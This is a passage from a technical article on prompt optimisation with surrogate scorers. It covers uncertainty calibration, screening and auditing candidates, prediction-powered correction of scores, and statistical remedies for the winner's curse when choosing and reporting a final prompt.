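With ten prompts in a group, each of these errors has a standard error of about 22% of its value, so the test can distinguish an error of 2 points from 8 but not 4 from 5. Noise in direct scoring also inflates the errors. If a group's true error is 2 points and each measured score has a standard error of 2.8, the apparent error is √(2² + 2.8²), or 3.4. The developer should subtract the squared noise from the squared error before comparing groups.

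*GPU Forecasters* applied a similar test to its surrogate, a language model that predicts program speed, by plotting the average error at each level of stated confidence. Training that rewarded only correct forecasts weakened the link between confidence and error. Adding a reward for well-calibrated confidence strengthened the link but increased the average error. One version of this calibrated training still helped the search find faster programs under most measurement budgets, so a surrogate with a higher average error can be more useful for search.

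The size of u also needs checking. If errors are normally distributed, about 68% of them should be smaller than u. *Graph-Based Bayesian Optimization for Quantum Circuit Architecture Search with Uncertainty Calibrated Surrogates* (2025) checks for this proportion and can replace u with a × u + b, where a and b are fitted to held-out results. For selection, this correction is equivalent to changing c, since adding b to every u leaves the ranking the same. It therefore doesn't help when u is large for the wrong prompts.

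The test set should include stress prompts, because an ensemble may estimate its errors well on ordinary prompts even if its members agree on a wrong prediction for a strange one. The developer should look especially for prompts with a small u and a large overestimate, since raising c would barely lower their scores.

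## Direct scoring during the search and at the final choice

A cautious scorer is less likely to select a bad prompt, but only running the language model with the selected prompt shows how well it works. A developer can use the scorer only to pick which candidates to run, then choose among those candidates by their measured results.

### Searches in which the scorer only screens

In *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation*, Hazman, Pham and colleagues treat each candidate as a list of edits to a hand-written prompt, such as swapping two sentences or deleting a phrase. An evolutionary search with direct scoring first finds a good list. The method then creates variants by changing where one edit applies, with ten variants for each position. The evolved prompts had 35 edits on average, so this step can produce more than 350 variants.

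Ten neural networks, trained on scores from the evolutionary search, predict how well each variant would do. Hazman and colleagues run the 25 variants with the highest average prediction and the 25 for which the predictions differ most, then keep the one with the best measured score. Penalising uncertainty steers a search away from prompts with uncertain predictions, but this search can try them because a wrong prediction wastes only some model calls. It can still miss good prompts if all ten predictions are too low.

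The variants beat the prompt from the evolutionary search in 11 of 12 combinations of task and language model, with an average improvement of about 3.5 points on the test sets. Hazman and colleagues did not compare this with running 50 random variants, so it is unclear how much the networks contributed.

Schneider and colleagues did make such a comparison. Their method, HbBoPs, uses a schedule called Hyperband, which tries many prompts on a few items, keeps the better half, doubles the number of items, and repeats. Ordinary Hyperband picks prompts at random, while HbBoPs picks them with a Gaussian process. Both versions choose the final prompt only from those scored on the whole validation set.

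The evaluation of HbBoPs covered ten tasks and three language models. Each task had 250 candidate prompts and a budget large enough to score 25 of them in full. On a scale where the best prompt has an error of 0 and the worst an error of 1, the selected prompts had an average test error of 0.150, compared with 0.214 for random search. Adding the Gaussian process to Hyperband reduced the validation error by 31%.

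In this experiment the surrogate mainly saved calls, and most of the benefit came early. With a quarter of the budget, the average error was 24% lower than that of a method by Shi and colleagues that uses no surrogate. With the full budget, the two methods had test errors of 0.150 and 0.159, and the median difference was close to zero for each language model.

*GPU Forecasters* tested screening in a search for faster GPU kernels, the low-level programs that carry out deep-learning calculations on graphics processors. The search generated four times as many candidates as usual but measured only the quarter that the surrogate ranked highest, so the number of measurements stayed the same. With screening, the search found a faster program than the ordinary search on three of six tasks and an equally fast one on a fourth. The ordinary search did better on the other two, by 5% and 7%, but both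 searches had nearly reached their final results on those tasks within the first few steps, which left little for screening to improve.

The paper also considers measuring only the candidates on which the surrogate is unsure and trusting its confident predictions. It uses stored results to check how confidence relates to error, but does not run a search with this rule. The rule would be risky in prompt selection because nobody would measure a prompt that the surrogate confidently overrated.

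### Random audits

The developer can also run a random sample of the rejected candidates to find good prompts that the scorer missed. No one appears to have tested this in a published prompt search, so the argument for it is based on calculation.

In a search with 140 candidates, auditing 14 of them on 50 items each takes 700 calls, fewer than an ordinary search uses in one expansion. If the scorer badly underrates 10% of the candidates, the audit has a 77% chance of including at least one of them. If it underrates only 2%, the chance is 25%, so the audit will often miss a rare fault.

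The developer may want to audit unusual prompts more often, since the scorer's errors are probably larger there. The developer then has to weight the results to estimate the average error across the whole search. Suppose a search produces 120 ordinary prompts, which the scorer overrates by 1 point on average, and 20 unusual ones, which it overrates by 9. Auditing 5% of the ordinary prompts and 50% of the unusual ones gives about 6 ordinary prompts and 10 unusual ones, with an unweighted average error of 6 points. Counting each audited ordinary prompt 20 times and each unusual one twice gives the correct average, 2.1 points.

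Scoring a sample of rejected prompts also gives only a lower bound on regret, because the sample may not include the best candidate. Hu and Tang say this of their own check of an optimizer, in which they scored the selected prompt, the five next best, and five random candidates.

Audited prompts can then be added to the training data. They include rejected prompts, which the shortlist does not, so they can correct the scorer's underestimates if they carry enough weight. In the legal experiment, 50 results for one new prompt would be 0.3% of the records, too few to change the fit much. Weighting all prompts equally, however many results each has, would raise the new prompt's share of the total weight to about 3%.

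After retraining the scorer, the developer can rescore all the stored candidates without model calls, and some that were rejected earlier may make the shortlist. The earlier tests measured the old scorer, so the developer needs to test the new one on audited prompts that were left out of the retraining.

Direct scoring during an iterative search also helps because the search can otherwise spend many rounds revising an overrated prompt. Suppose a prompt's true accuracy is 70% and the scorer predicts 80%. Running the prompt on 100 clauses measures its accuracy with a standard error of 4.6 points, so one or two checks would probably reveal the problem. Checking the parent prompt this way in every expansion of the legal search would reduce the saving from 800 calls per expansion to 700 and raise the break-even point from 19 expansions to 22.

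### Correcting predictions with a direct sample

A developer who has run a prompt on some of the items can combine the results with the scorer's predictions for all of them:

corrected score = average prediction over all items + average of (observed − predicted) over the sampled items

Here an observed result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the scorer predicts an average accuracy of 88% over 8,279 clauses. The developer runs the prompt on 200 random clauses and finds 81% correct. The scorer's average prediction for those 200 was 87%, so the corrected score is 88 + (81 − 87), or 82%.

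Survey statisticians call this formula the difference estimator, as *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) points out. Machine learning researchers call it prediction-powered inference. It removes the scorer's bias because the average prediction for a random sample of clauses equals, in expectation, the average for all of them, so the two cancel and leave the prompt's true accuracy. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves this for samples of any size. The sampled clauses must not have been in the scorer's training data, or the scorer's errors on them may be unusually small.

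PromptEval also combines results with predictions, but it uses the predictions only to fill in missing answers and does not use the observed errors to correct the predictions. If the scorer overrates a prompt by 8 points on every clause and the language model has answered 200 of the 8,279 clauses, PromptEval's estimate would still be almost 8 points too high.

Removing the bias does not guarantee a more precise estimate. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the uncertainty from the labelled sample depends on the residuals, the differences between observed and predicted results. The correction saves calls only if the residuals vary less than the results themselves.

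The table shows this for a prompt with 90% accuracy and a scorer that predicts whether each answer is right or wrong and makes equal numbers of errors in both directions. The variance of the results is 0.09, and the variance of the residuals equals the scorer's error rate. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) measures the benefit by effective sample size, the number of direct results that would give the same precision without predictions.

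| Pair-level accuracy of the scorer | Variance of residuals | Effective size of 200 runs | Effective size with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.03 | 600 | 654 |
| 93% | 0.07 | 257 | 319 |
| 85% | 0.15 | 120 | 206 |

With the least accurate scorer, the corrected estimate is worse than direct scoring alone. The last column shows the estimate with every prediction in the formula multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1, which avoids this problem. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any fixed weight keeps the estimate unbiased, and a suitable one makes it at least as precise as direct scoring alone. The best weight is the covariance of results and predictions divided by the variance of the predictions, which here gives 0.83, 0.61 and 0.17.

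The developer has to estimate this weight, and estimating it from the same small sample can introduce a slight bias. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) describes a version that splits the sample in two and recalibrates the predictions for each half using results from the other half.

With the correction, even a prompt-blind predictor can make the estimate of one prompt's accuracy more precise. If it predicts which clauses are hard, its residuals vary less than the results do. But it doesn't help compare two prompts on the same clauses, because its predictions are the same for both and cancel. To reduce the number of calls needed to choose between prompts, a scorer has to predict on which clauses their results will differ.

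Macro F1 is not an average over clauses, so the formula does not apply to it directly. The developer can correct the accuracy separately for fair and unfair clauses, then calculate macro F1 from the two results. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to other quantities that are not simple averages.

The guarantee covers only a prompt that the developer chose before seeing the sampled results, so it does not cover the highest of several corrected scores. If ten prompts are equally good and their corrected scores have independent errors with a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be 3.1 points too high on average. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) observes that most of this research assumes a sampling plan that does not depend on earlier results, and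 develops a method for ranking language models when it does. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) instead gives error bounds that hold for all the comparisons in a fixed list at once. The developer may then choose any candidate on the list, but both samples must be independent of how the candidates were constructed.

### How reused items inflate direct scores

Direct scoring has its own version of the optimizer's curse, which Hu and Tang measured in October 2026. In their main experiment, a small Qwen2.5 model improved its own instruction over 20 rounds. In each round it saw the current instruction and four of its mistakes, wrote four revisions, and kept the best one if it outscored the current instruction. The search used the same 16, 64 or 256 items for scoring in every round. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 held-out items.

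The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang registered their hypotheses before starting the runs and repeated each main condition with eight random seeds. The final instruction's score in the search exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256 items.

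The score could rise steadily during the search even when the instructions were not improving. On Banking77 with 16 items, it rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The first revision of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later revisions improved on the instruction they replaced.

Hu and Tang found the same problem in two established prompt optimizers, GEPA and MIPROv2. MIPROv2 proposes a fixed set of instructions and uses a statistical model to decide which combinations to try. The table shows average gains, in percentage points, from searches with 16 items. The "simple search" is Hu and Tang's own procedure with the newer Qwen3.5-4B, started from an already good instruction.

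| Search | Task | Gain on the search's own items | Gain on held-out items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, from a one-sentence instruction | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| | GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GEPA, restarted from its own best result | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| MIPROv2 | TREC | about 11 | 5.8 |
| | Banking77 | about 5 | −1.6 |
| Simple search, from a good instruction | TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 |
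| | Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 |

These figures concern the validation scores that GEPA uses to choose between candidates. They do not contradict GEPA's published results, because Agrawal and colleagues measured accuracy on separate test sets.

Scoring prompts on more items made the scores more accurate but did not always lead to better prompts. On TREC, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 24.2 points with 256 items and 13.7 with 16. On GSM8K, the difference was within the noise. GEPA did no better with more items, probably because each candidate used more of the budget. With a budget of 2,250 calls, it collected 91 candidates when it had 16 validation items and 9 when it had 256.

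Stricter rules for accepting a revision did not help either. One rule chose the best revision on half of the items and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. Across all settings, it ended 1.6 points below the simple rule, with a standard error of 1.2. Requiring a conventional significance test lost 7 to 12 points of the gain on TREC because the test rejected many real improvements. A confirmation step can therefore prevent false reports of progress without improving the final prompt.

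Hu and Tang corrected the reported gains by scoring the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items that the search had never used. This took 128 calls, a tenth of the budget of a search with 16 items. The check removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. Many of the gains are no larger than 5.7 points, so a single check of this size can't show whether a small improvement is real. Hu and Tang estimate that confirming a small improvement would take a few hundred items.

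The experiments used instructions and small Qwen models, and none of the searches relied on predictions from prompt text alone. A surrogate search that scores its finalists on fresh items avoids the inflation from reusing items over many rounds. Choosing among the finalists still inflates the winner's score, but by less.

### A budget for the final choice

In the legal experiment, a developer could take ten finalists from the surrogate search and run each on 400 fresh clauses, for 4,000 calls. This would raise the fixed number of calls from 15,000 to 19,000, so the surrogate search would break even after 24 expansions instead of 19. Over an average search of 35 expansions, it would make 22,080 calls, 29% fewer than the 31,080 in an ordinary search.

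That comparison is biased against the surrogate, because an ordinary search also inflates its scores by reusing clauses and needs a similar check. If both searches include this check, the break-even point stays at 19.

One of the ten places should go to the starting prompt, so the developer can tell whether the search improved on it. Some of the others can go to prompts that the scorer rated highly but with great uncertainty, as in the search by Hazman and colleagues.

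An accuracy of 90% measured on 400 clauses has a standard error of 1.5 points. But a random sample of 400 contains only about 44 unfair clauses, so if the prompt finds 70% of them, that figure has a standard error of about 7 points. Sampling more unfair clauses makes the figure more precise, as the table shows for a prompt that also labels 92.5% of fair clauses correctly. The accuracy and macro F1 are weighted by the natural share of each class, so they are estimates for real contracts.

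| Unfair clauses | Fair clauses | Standard error of share found | Standard error of accuracy | Standard error of macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 356 | 6.9 points | 1.5 points | 0.030 |
| 120 | 280 | 4.2 points | 1.5 points | 0.025 |
| 200 | 200 | 3.2 points | 1.7 points | 0.027 |

Equal numbers are best for measuring the share of unfair clauses found, but not for macro F1, which also depends on false alarms among the much more common fair clauses. For this prompt, about 120 unfair clauses give the most precise estimate of macro F1.

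The 400 clauses could come from the 3,784 in the test set, leaving the rest for later checks. They should also come from contracts that the search did not use, because companies often copy standard wording, so a clause with a new number may repeat text the search has already used. Hu and Tang found that 12 of their 600 held-out TREC questions had exact copies among the items available to the search. Removing them barely changed the results.

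### Comparing finalists on the same items

The developer should run all ten finalists on the same clauses. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) compared eight configurations of one language model on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the winner's score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by 3.1 points on average. When each answered its own 8 questions, the gap was 18.9 points.

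Both designs in that comparison used the same number of questions, but the shared design used 512 calls and the separate design only 64. Much of the difference therefore comes from having more results for each configuration. Using the same questions for every configuration should still help at an equal number of calls, because errors common to all the configurations cannot change their order.

Shared clauses also allow a paired comparison with the starting prompt. Only the clauses on which the two prompts give different results matter:

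gain = (w − l) / n

standard error = √( w + l − (w − l)² / n ) / n

Here w is the number of clauses that only the new prompt labels correctly, l is the number that only the starting prompt labels correctly, and n is the total. Suppose the starting prompt labels 336 of 400 clauses correctly and the new one 348, with w = 32 and l = 20. The gain is 3 points, with a standard error of 1.8 points and a 95% interval from −0.5 to 6.5 points. If the prompts had run on separate samples of 400, the standard error would have been about 2.5 points, and matching the paired precision would have taken almost twice as many clauses per sample. If the sample has extra unfair clauses, the developer has to calculate the gain for each class and weight the two gains by the classes' natural shares.

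A sample of 400 clauses reliably separates prompts only if they differ by several points. If two prompts give different results on 20% of clauses, one that is 10 points worse will almost never score higher on the sample, but one that is 2 points worse will do so nearly one time in five. This stage therefore removes badly overrated prompts but may leave the order of the best few uncertain, which does little harm because any of them would be a good choice.

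### Reporting the winner's score

The winner's score from this stage is too high on average, because the developer picked the highest of ten. If all ten finalists had an accuracy of 90% and independent errors, the excess would average 2.3 points. Shared clauses reduce this excess, to 1.6 points if half of each score's error variance is common to all the finalists.

Viakhirev and colleagues give an upper limit that requires no assumption about the shape of the errors. If the errors of M candidates are positively correlated or uncorrelated, the average excess can't be larger than

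(M − 1) / M × √(sum of the squared standard errors)

For ten finalists with standard errors of 1.5 points, the limit is 4.3 points. This is cautious, since the limit was 4.5 to 11.7 times the actual excess in the middle half of the tests with shared items.

The simplest remedy is to run the winner and the starting prompt on another fresh sample of 400 clauses. This takes 800 calls, which moves the break-even point from 24 expansions to 25. The winner's new score is unbiased because the developer chose that prompt before seeing these results. At 90% accuracy, the score's 95% interval is about ±2.9 percentage points.

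If there are no more labelled clauses, the developer can widen the interval from the first sample. The Bonferroni correction gives each of the ten finalists a 99.5% interval, about ±4.2 points, so that all ten intervals contain their true values at the same time at least 95% of the time. The winner's interval is then valid however the developer chose the winner from the ten.

This interval is wider than necessary if most of the finalists were clearly worse than the winner. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) introduces the zoom correction, which focuses on the candidates close enough to the winner to have won by luck. If three finalists are close and the other seven are far behind, the interval is roughly ±3.6 points. If one prompt is far ahead of the rest, the interval approaches the ordinary one. The method doesn't require independent errors, so it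 suits finalists that share clauses.

Other methods calculate the interval from the distribution of scores given that this particular candidate won. Zrnic and Fithian point out that these intervals are often very wide when several candidates are close. Holding back some of the data for the final estimate is valid but leaves less for choosing the winner. For a prompt developer who can label or reserve more clauses, a second sample is usually worth the small extra effort.

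### When to reject the scorer's choice

If another finalist does better in direct scoring than the prompt with the highest predicted score, the developer should use that finalist. Its lower predicted score is no longer a reason to reject it, because the developer now has results for both prompts on 400 clauses.

The winner should also have to beat the starting prompt. How much evidence to require should depend on how disruptive a change would be. With the interval above, from −0.5 to 6.5 points, a developer whose starting prompt is already in use might keep it or collect more results. If nobody uses the starting prompt yet, it is reasonable to pick the new one for a likely 3-point gain. Hu and Tang's results suggest that requiring statistical significance every time would mean rejecting real improvements.

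Some failures should rule out a prompt whatever its overall score. A team that reviews contracts might require a prompt to find at least 70% of unfair clauses. The prompt that Lee and colleagues' logistic scorer selected would fail this requirement. It was 90% accurate overall but, by the earlier estimate, found only about a third of the unfair clauses. The developer should set such limits before seeing the results, because it is tempting to relax them for a prompt that otherwise does well.

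A large gap between a prompt's predicted and measured scores is stronger evidence of a problem with the scorer than with the prompt. Suppose the scorer's typical error on held-out prompts was 3 points, but it predicted 94% for a finalist that scored 85%. If the measured score has a standard error of 1.8 points, the gap is about 2.6 times what these two sources of error would normally produce together. One such gap is still weak evidence, because prompts selected for their high predictions are likely to score somewhat lower when measured. If most of the finalists fall short by this much, the search has probably reached prompts for which the scorer's predictions are unreliable.

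The audits then show whether the shortlist is still useful. If randomly chosen rejects score about as well as the finalists on the same items, the scorer is no better than chance at choosing prompts in this search, and the developer should use the remaining calls to score more candidates directly. If the finalists score clearly better, the developer can keep using the scorer to screen candidates, even though its predicted scores are too high.

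Changing the language model makes all the stored predictions doubtful, but the existing finalists are still candidates. The developer has to rerun them, along with the starting prompt, on the version of the model that will be used.
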